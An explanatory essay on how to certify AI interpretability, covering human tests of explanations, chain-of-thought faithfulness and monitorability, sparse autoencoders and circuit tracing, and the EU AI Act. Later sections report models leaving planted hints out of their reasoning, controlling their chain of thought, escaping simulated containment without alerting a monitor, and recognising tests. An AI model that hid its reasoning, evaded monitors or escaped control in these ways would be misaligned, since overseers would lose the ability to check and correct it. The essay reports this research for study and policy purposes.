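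Even when the explanations were 100% correct, many participants predicted labels at close to chance. Another 23 of the 51 predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, so the average of 69% is a poor summary of how individuals did. Of those 23, nine described the wrong rule afterwards and two described none, though some of them may have found the rule hard to put into words.

Baer and colleagues used artificial lines and no real AI, which let them set the correctness of each explanation exactly. Their percentages measure how much an explanation overlapped with the right place, so they aren't thresholds for a surrogate's fidelity. Because the experiment had no group without explanations, it can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

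### Simple models that people can see

Baer and colleagues tested something like a post-hoc explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better when they can read the model itself, as a supporter of inherently interpretable models might expect. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw a model with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could read the model's formula, and the other half saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same predictions for almost every flat in the test, so only the presentation differed.

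In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's estimates. They were no more likely than the others to follow those estimates on ordinary flats, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers then showed everyone a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price estimate was far too high. People who could read the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

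The later experiments suggest why. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the readable formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms, and again the disadvantage essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from how unusual the flat was. A loan officer with a one-page scorecard could make the same mistake, adding up the points correctly without noticing that someone had entered the applicant's monthly income as annual income.

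This is a weak argument for hiding formulas. The researchers found the bathroom problem by reading the formula, and used that problem to choose the trap. An auditor who spends an afternoon studying a readable model may find faults that a busy user overlooks.

### Explanations that persuade

Experts can also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income, one of two popular explanation tools, and a tutorial. The researchers had built in six common problems. For example, they had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made 38-year-olds look unusually likely to have high incomes. On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One of them noticed the jump at 38 and concluded that "the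 explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

The team then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. They were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but judged it about as ready for use. About two thirds of all respondents rated it favourably. However, people read the charts of an inherently interpretable model more accurately than those SHAP produced for a more complicated one, which gives some support to Rudin's argument.

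Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked whether explanations lead to better decisions. They noticed a flaw in earlier studies that found that they do. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and about 75% of the time with an AI and its explanations, but the AI alone scored 87%. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, they improve just by agreeing with it more often, so an explanation that makes them agree more looks helpful.

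Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, book reviews or questions from a law school admission test, with around 100 in each condition. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most, were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

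The average was flat, but on the beer reviews and the admission test, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were obvious enough to make people wary. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly even when a human expert wrote the explanations.

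### Does the pattern hold?

Most recent evidence suggests that explanations improve people's performance little beyond what the AI's advice alone does. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles. People who had an AI's advice and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had only the advice by just 0.09. If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 0.09 gain would be less than one point. The gain from adding explanations was 0.05 in the most carefully run studies, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.28 in the weakest. No type of explanation was reliably better than the others.

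*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments that used highlighted images as explanations, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while features of the explanations mattered surprisingly little. People also over-rely on AI when it gives fluent written explanations. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about new inventions. Evaluators who read the AI's written reasons relied on its recommendations more than those who saw only the recommendations.

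Medicine offers the best evidence on the other side. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 23 of 34 studies found better diagnoses with explanations. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the doctors had gained an AI assistant as well as its explanations, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. The gap between Haag's 0.52 and 0.09 reflects the same distinction. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often raised doctors' trust in good systems and lowered it in poor ones. But individual doctors often couldn't tell a correct recommendation from an incorrect one.

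Feedback may explain some of the variation. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies and found that explanations tended to help when people also learned whether each decision had been right. Without that feedback, explanations were associated with worse results than the better of the two, human or AI, achieved alone. Explanations may therefore help the lender's officers less, because they can wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults and never find out whether someone they refused would have repaid.

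### Feeling that one understands

In a study by Baer and colleagues, satisfaction surveys were least informative about the flawed explanations that a certifier would most want to reject. Among participants given the worst explanations, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guesses. With perfect explanations, 59% agreed. Participants' ratings were weakly to moderately related to their accuracy when the explanations were perfect, and mostly unrelated when they were not.

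Satisfaction ratings can miss whether an explanation helps people. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people who received useful explanations made an average error of 2.52, compared with 2.87 for people who received none and 3.05 for people whose explanations had no useful content. Satisfaction after the practice round did not differ significantly between the three groups. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by an AI raised 128 people's ratings of their own understanding and trust. Their understanding may have improved, but ratings alone can't establish that.

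An explanation also helps only if people choose to read it. Rand (2026), in an article for *Harvard Business Review*, describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers. They often chose not to learn why an AI considered one borrower riskier than another, even though the reason could have revealed the influence of race or sex. They skipped the explanation most often when their bonuses depended on repayment. A test that requires everyone to read the explanation will overstate how much it helps in workplaces where people don't read it.

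A certificate based on a human test should therefore name the task as well as the audience and the model version. For example, it might state that refused applicants could predict what would reverse the decision. A buyer can use that claim, but can't infer from it whether loan officers will catch the model's mistakes.

### A human test for the lender

For the applicants, the certifier could recruit 200 adults who have applied for credit in the past few years and do not work for the lender. It picks 100 past refusals and gives each one to two people. Both see the application and the decision, but only one sees the lender's explanation. Both then predict the model's decision on the same 20 altered versions of the application, ten of which the model approves. The certifier keeps the versions secret and includes some with two changes and some with unusual applicants.

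An average could hide a group split between people who understood and people who guessed, so the pass mark should count people. Someone who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. The standard might require two things:

- At least 70 of the 100 people who read the explanation get 16 or more right.
- This group's success rate beats the comparison group's by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lies wholly above 20 percentage points.

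If 74 people succeed with the explanation and 38 without it, the gain is 36 points, with an interval from about 23 to 49, and the lender passes. If 50 succeed without it, the interval runs from about 11 to 37 and the lender fails, because common sense may explain much of the success. The figures 70 and 20 are a committee's choice, which it would have to defend. Seventy is demanding, since fewer than half of Baer and colleagues' participants did this well even with perfect explanations, but people may find the lender's task easier because debts and missed payments are more familiar than wavy lines.

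The officers need a different test because their job includes catching mistakes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as giving up a correct decision after seeing wrong advice, so the certifier has to record each officer's decision before showing the advice. The certifier could plant errors in some of the files, such as monthly income entered in the wrong box, then give half the officers the score alone and the other half the score with its explanation. The lender would fail if officers who saw explanations gave up correct decisions more often than the others, by more than a small margin set in advance. Asking officers to decide first may make them more alert, as it seems to have done in the experiment with flats. In that case, the result would apply only if the lender also made them decide first at work.

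Neither test replaces rerunning the model to check the reasons an explanation gives. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) cautions that an explanation can help people predict a model's behavior without describing how the model reaches its decisions.

### Is it too slow and expensive?

A study like this could be impractical to run for every release, especially for a lender that retrains its model every few months. Recruiting officers would be expensive, and a small firm might not employ enough of them. The applicants' test would be easier to repeat. Baer and colleagues paid their 200 participants £3 each, or about £600 in total, and half of them finished in little more than 12 minutes. Designing the cases and analysing the answers would cost far more, but a certifier could reuse much of the design.

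Makers of medical devices such as infusion pumps and insulin pens already test their products on people, and these devices still reach the market. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends that manufacturers watch at least 15 people from each distinct user group, such as nurses and patients, carry out the tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm. Participants should normally not be the manufacturer's employees. When a manufacturer changes a device already on sale, it can limit the new test to the aspects of use that the change affects.

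The comparison supports the principle better than it supports the sample size. Fifteen people are enough to reveal most of the serious problems with a device's buttons and labels, but too few to measure a success rate precisely. Even if all 15 succeeded, the true rate could be as low as about 82%. Another difference is that an insulin pen works the same way until someone redesigns it, whereas retraining an AI system can change the reasons for a refusal while the letter looks the same.

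The lender could run the full test for its first certificate and a smaller one after routine retraining. Baer and colleagues calculate that, if the new version is really no worse, 50 people per version would usually be enough to rule out a drop of more than 10 percentage points in average accuracy. If retraining changes which inputs matter most, the certifier should ask for the full test again.

Some developers will want to replace the participants with language models, which are even cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that these models can predict the answer without using the explanation. A certifier can detect this by giving the model the same cases without the explanation. If it predicts equally well, its correct answers are not evidence that the explanation would help an applicant.

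## Can a large language model meet an interpretability standard?

Suppose the lender replaces its loan model with a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. The new model reads the application form, six months of bank statements and the applicant's covering letter, then writes a decision and, if it refuses the loan, a fluent page of reasons. The lender also uses it to answer customers' questions and summarise complaints. A refused applicant may find her page of reasons clearer than anything the old explanation tool produced.

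The tests for the old loan model do not transfer easily to a language model. Fidelity is easy to count when the only answers are "approve" and "refuse", but not when two letters give similar reasons in different words. In a deletion test, removing one word from a letter can change what the rest of it means. The old model's twenty inputs made 190 pairs that could interact, while 3,000 words make about 4.5 million. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can also give different outputs, with different explanations, on two runs with the same input. A tester who changes the postcode and gets a different decision has to run both versions several times before concluding that the postcode caused the difference.

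Evidence from testing the model on refusal letters also doesn't cover complaint summaries, so each use needs its own test. If the lender rents the model from a developer that updates it every few months, the version the certifier tested may no longer be available when the certificate expires.

The lender can avoid much of this by narrowing the task. If the model reads a form with fixed fields and may answer only "approve" or "refuse", a certifier can rerun it on altered applications much as before. That would show which changes reverse a decision, but not how the model reached it. As evidence of how the model reached a decision, a developer can offer the model's own stated reasons, the reasoning it writes out before answering, or an analysis of its internal computation.

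### Asking the model why

A language model produces its reasons in the same way as any other text, so a convincing refusal letter may have little to do with what caused the refusal. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models with a version of the what-if task. Each model judged a case, such as whether a person in census data earned more than $50,000, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its judgement on a real case that differed in at most two details, with and without the explanation. The researchers scored the explanations by

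gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's explanations of its own answers were also more useful than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that a model has some access to its own criteria that an outside observer lacks.

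Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. At a rate of 7%, which is typical of the larger models, about four of the lender's 60 refused applicants would receive a misleading letter.

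In the income task, the explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead when the second case differed in education, but no more likely to mislead when it differed in sex or race. This is mildly reassuring for a regulator who fears that models hide discrimination. However, every question had only two possible answers and the predictors were language models, so the experiment cannot show that an applicant would learn as much from a letter.

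### Reasoning before the answer

Many models write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether the steps are faithful, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

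In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and differences in training predicted it better than size did. For hints that tempted a model to defer to someone's opinion, the rate was 53.9%, lower than for most other hints.

A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A refused applicant normally sees only the final answer, and the lender may see little more. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave its customers only summaries of the reasoning, while some of Anthropic's models omitted the reasoning by default. A certifier would need the developer's cooperation to inspect the original reasoning.

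The measured rate at which models mention hints also depends on how their responses are classified. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A standard that required models to mention 70% of hints could therefore pass or fail the same model depending on the classifier. Even a perfect score would cover only the hints that the tester planted. A model could mention every hint attributed to a professor and still leave out a postcode that influenced its decision.

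Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs a different test:

- The model may have settled on an answer already and written a justification for it. Planted hints can expose this.
- Writing the steps may help the model compute its answer even though the words do not describe the computation. Testers can alter or remove steps and see whether the answer changes as expected.
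- The exact wording may carry information that a reader cannot see. Testers can paraphrase the steps and check whether the model still does as well.

An unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring its actions alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the 2025 paper behind that finding, scores a monitor, usually another language model, by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, so this measure avoids the problem of the surrogate that reproduced every refusal by refusing everyone.

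This score measures monitorability, which is narrower than interpretability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor can stop an AI agent without knowing why it acted as it did, much as a bank can spot a fraudulent transfer without knowing why the clerk made it.

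### Why written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

The case for relying on a chain of thought is strongest when a task is too hard for the model to do without one, because the important steps then have to pass through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, called monitoring this text a useful but possibly fragile opportunity. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such monitoring and other foundations of oversight might erode.

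AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that tests of new models suggest several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some have weakened faster than AISI expected.

The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A loan decision may well involve less work than one of these problems, so the lender could no longer assume that its model needed its written reasoning to reach a decision.

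Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In another test, AISI told models to break out of simulated containment while a monitor watched only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, against the weakest containment, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The models were told to do these things, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do them in ordinary use.

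Developers report a similar trend. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the chain's contents. Models that were better at predicting text in their initial training could do more without a chain, and some design changes had the same effect. Later training by reward, and training on text from other models, could increase control. Wang and colleagues call both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

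A certificate based on a model's written reasoning would need a new test for every version of the model, including a check of how well that version does the task without writing out its reasoning.

### Finding features inside the model

Researchers can analyse a model's internal computation without trusting anything it writes. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of thousands of numbers, which it revises in layer after layer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), explains that these numbers are hard to read because most of the model's artificial neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts. They do so because overlapping the concepts, which researchers call superposition, lets the model store more of them than it has neurons.

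A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate the jumble. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the list of numbers, x, at one layer. The autoencoder converts each list into a much longer one, perhaps a million entries called features, and then uses the features to rebuild the original. In its basic form, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … )

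where x̂ is the rebuilt list and each f is the activity of one feature, which cannot fall below zero. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list. The second penalises activity, much as the λK in the earlier formula for rule lists penalised extra rules, so only a few features are active for any one word. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most and give it a label, a job they now often leave to another language model.

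Amodei's examples include features for hedging and for music that expresses discontent. He reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The count of 30 million is generous, since *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's paper on the work, reported that about 65% of the features in its largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of ten million words and word pieces.

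### Tracing a circuit

A list of features does not show how the model gets from a question to an answer. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic described in two papers in March 2025, is meant to show the steps for one prompt at a time.

Researchers first replace parts of the model with transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that use features to predict each part's output. They run this replacement model on the prompt and add correction terms wherever it differs from the original. They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, which produces a diagram with thousands of links. Finally, they remove the weak links and group similar features by hand.

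Amodei describes the diagram for a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The same research compared internal steps with stated reasons. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, which is a valid way to add the numbers but not the method the diagram shows.

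### How researchers check the results

The California swap is an intervention, in which researchers change a feature and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. In another, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A certifier could look for a feature for poor neighbourhoods, suppress it and rerun the applications the lender refused. If some were then approved, she would have evidence that the feature can affect decisions. She still wouldn't know whether its label covered everything the feature represents. If no decisions changed, the model might hold the same information elsewhere.

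A stricter check uses models or tasks with known answers. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that turns a short program into the parameters of a small language model, so researchers know exactly which steps their methods should find. On larger models, the results for sparse autoencoders have been disappointing. *AxBench* (2025) tested ways of detecting and controlling 500 concepts and found that simpler methods did better than autoencoders at both, with plain prompting giving the best control. *MIB* (2025), another benchmark, found that autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating a concept within a model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported in 2025 that a simple classifier, trained directly on a model's internal numbers, detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did. The team decided to give autoencoders a lower priority.

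Amodei describes a more encouraging exercise in which an Anthropic team deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. According to *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. Since the successful teams had both, the result supports giving auditors more access but does not show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

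Researchers also measure how much of a model an explanation accounts for, and much remains unexplained. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet captured at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations at one layer. When OpenAI put an autoencoder's reconstruction of GPT-4's activations back into the model in 2024, it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In Anthropic's circuit research, a replacement model standing in for a small model chose the same next word as the original about half the time. The circuit diagrams gave the researchers satisfying insight for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried.

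An autoencoder can also find convincing features where there is little to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models with random parameters, and an automatic scorer rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Adebayo and colleagues used a similar check on explanations of image classifiers in 2018, and a committee would be wise to require it for autoencoders too.

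*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes small language models trained with nearly all of their connections set to zero. Their circuits for simple tasks were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. Of the work discussed here, these models come closest to Rudin's inherently interpretable models, but they are inefficient to train and remained far less capable than commercial ones.

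### More than one explanation can fit

Suppose a small network in the lender's system flags an application when either the form or the bank statement, but not both, shows that the applicant is self-employed. The network might compare the documents and flag any difference, or it might check separately for "form yes, statement no" and "form no, statement yes". Both explanations predict the right output in all four possible cases.

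Examining a network's internals may not settle which explanation of its behaviour is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical rules and searched exhaustively for explanations. They found many circuits that perfectly reproduced a network's behaviour, and many interpretations of each circuit. Several algorithms also passed intervention tests on the same network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may translate between the two in arbitrarily complicated ways. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched an algorithm for a task to a language model that could not do the task because its parameters were random.

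A developer with a free choice of translation could therefore show a certifier a harmless algorithm that passes every intervention. Certifiers could guard against this by allowing only simple translations, as most researchers already do, but that assumes the model stores its concepts simply. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. That may be enough for an engineer, but a regulator who wants to know whether a refusal depended on ethnicity needs to rule out the rival explanation.

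### Should release depend on it?

Amodei's essay argues that interpretability is urgent. He expected extremely capable systems as early as 2026 or 2027 and thought it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He hoped for the equivalent of an MRI scan that would reveal whether a model tends to deceive or seek power, and bet that it would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

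More recent proposals for conditions on developers concern models' written reasoning, which is easier to inspect. Davies and Bearman summarise several. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan want developers who move away from visible reasoning to demonstrate that their models have not become harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues want outsiders to verify each model's "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. This figure depends on the model's design, so a certifier would not have to judge whether a chain of thought reflected the model's actual reasoning. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues on grounds of accountability that making AI more capable must not reduce our ability to scrutinise it.

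Critics doubt that internal analysis will ever be ready for this role. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argue that systems this complex may not reduce to mechanisms a person can follow, and that years of research have yielded little of practical use. The benchmark results support their claim about current usefulness, though the auditing exercise suggests that the research has some practical value. Requiring internal analysis today would probably produce thousands of labelled features that no certifier could check.

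Behavioural testing is the obvious alternative, and the lender's certifier should rely mainly on it. The certifier can change the postcode on a thousand applications and count the reversed decisions without understanding the model's internal features. Such testing is less reliable for a powerful agent that can tell when it is being tested. In one of the pre-release tests that 凤凰网科技 describes, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Internal analysis can help. For its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed features related to recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests.

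In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, doubted that either internal analysis or behavioural testing could give high confidence that an advanced system was safe. He recommended using both as imperfect layers of defence. This seems right for frontier models, but it is awkward for certification because a certifier has to say how several weak results add up to a pass.

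None of the standards described so far gives her a threshold for doing so, and developers' reports are not much more help. Davies and Bearman examined disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to October 2026. All three fully reported how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought. None reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and the companies had no standard benchmark for comparing how well monitors catch harmful behaviour.

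OpenAI treats monitorability as a core part of its safety cases, the documents in which it argues that a system is safe enough. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, notes that key evidence for GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour came from monitoring its reasoning. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well that reasoning could be monitored, but released the model anyway. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

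Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly disclose five indicators, including faithfulness and the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss. They deliberately do not prescribe particular tests, partly because developers might train their models to pass them (Goodhart's law). They also do not set pass marks, so a certifier would have to choose both the test and the threshold to fail a model on these indicators.

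## What does the law require people to be able to understand?

The companies that build large language models mostly decide for themselves what to test and disclose, but a lender in the European Union has less freedom. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's examples include credit scoring that can deny people a loan. One reason the Commission gives for the law is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision.

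Suppose a software company built the loan model and sold it to the lender. In the Act's terms, the company is the provider, because it developed the system and markets it under its own name. The lender is the deployer, because it uses the system in its business.

### Three articles of the AI Act

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions for use, which the German engineering association VDE calls a core element of transparency. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, among other things. Two of the required items come close to interpretability: a description of any ability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and any information that helps the deployer interpret that output. Both are required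 only "where applicable", so a provider whose model has no explanation function might leave them out. It would still have to meet the general transparency requirement, which has no such exception.

The Act sets the required degree of transparency according to the legal duties of the provider and the deployer, such as monitoring the system and assigning people to oversee it. But it refers only to the duties in one section, which does not include a lender's duty to explain decisions to applicants. A lender could therefore receive everything it needs for the duties in that section and still be unable to tell an applicant why the model gave her that score.

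Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system, here the loan officers. The provider must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems, correctly interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the article creates design and information duties for providers and operational duties for deployers. The Act mentions interpretation tools only as something to take into account. An officer who has had an hour's training on over-reliance presumably counts as aware of it, even if she then accepts all the model's scores.

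Under Article 86, people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including credit scoring. A recital, which is not binding but helps courts interpret the Act, adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

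| Article | Who has to understand | What they should be able to do or obtain | Who owes it to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The deployer (the lender) | Interpret the output and use it appropriately | The provider |
| 14 | Human overseers (the loan officers) | Correctly interpret the output, and disregard it where necessary | The provider, with some measures left to the deployer |
| 86 | The affected person (the applicant) | Obtain an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision | The deployer |

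None of these articles includes a test, and the Act's list of definitions has no entry for "interpret" or "explanation". Suppose the loan model displays a score of 560, and the manual says that about one in eight applicants with that score fails to repay. Under the text of Article 13, one certifier could reasonably decide that the officers can interpret the output because they know what the score means, while another could reasonably decide that they can't because they don't know which inputs produced it and so can't tell when it is wrong.

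### What the harmonised standards are for

The EU expects harmonised standards to settle such questions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists transparency and human oversight among the areas for which the Commission has requested standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers, and each draft has an annex that matches its clauses to those parts. A provider can ignore the standard, but then has to defend its own reading of "interpret".

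The Commission sent its request to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. The Commission updated the request that June and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed.

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which Europe's trade union confederation helps to produce, reports that the draft failed its public enquiry in January 2026. Too few national members voted for it, and those that did represented too little of the population. The enquiry also drew 1,288 comments. By July, a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed the standard as published. On 19 October the Commission announced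 that the Official Journal had cited it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

EN 18286 gained legal effect under the Act when its citation in October created the presumption of compliance, not when it was published in July. That presumption covers how a provider organises its work, so the company that built the loan model can now use the standard to show that it has suitable procedures and records, but not that a loan officer can interpret the score. As of October, the other standards the Commission had requested for high-risk systems were still in development.

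If a lender uses a large language model to score applicants, the whole scoring system is high-risk, and Articles 13, 14 and 86 apply to it as they would to the old loan model. But the Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models themselves. It instead refers their developers to a code of practice, which does not create a presumption of compliance.

### Where "interpret" might get a definition

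The most likely place to find a testable meaning of "interpret" is prEN 18229, the *AI trustworthiness framework* ("pr" marks a draft). Its structure has changed so often that a part number is ambiguous without a date. In February 2026, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. By March, the Serbian standards body's catalogue page, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), listed a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By July, the draft had three separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight. VDE's February article on human oversight therefore refers readers to Part 1 for a subject that is now in Part 3.

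Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went to public enquiry in May. The draft specifies how a provider should decide which events a system records and how to store the records. The records could help an auditor reconstruct what the loan model did on a given day, but a record of inputs and scores does not explain how one led to the other.

Part 3 followed in August. DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft for about €105 and took comments until 7 October, according to its page for the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN's published table of contents lists clauses on helping "designated persons" interpret outputs and on training material for them. Together they take up about a page of the 29-page document, roughly half the space given to remote biometric identification. A separate clause on testing for automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine,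 looks more promising. Article 14 requires only that overseers be enabled to stay aware of this tendency. A test with planted errors, like the one described earlier for loan officers, could measure whether they resist it.

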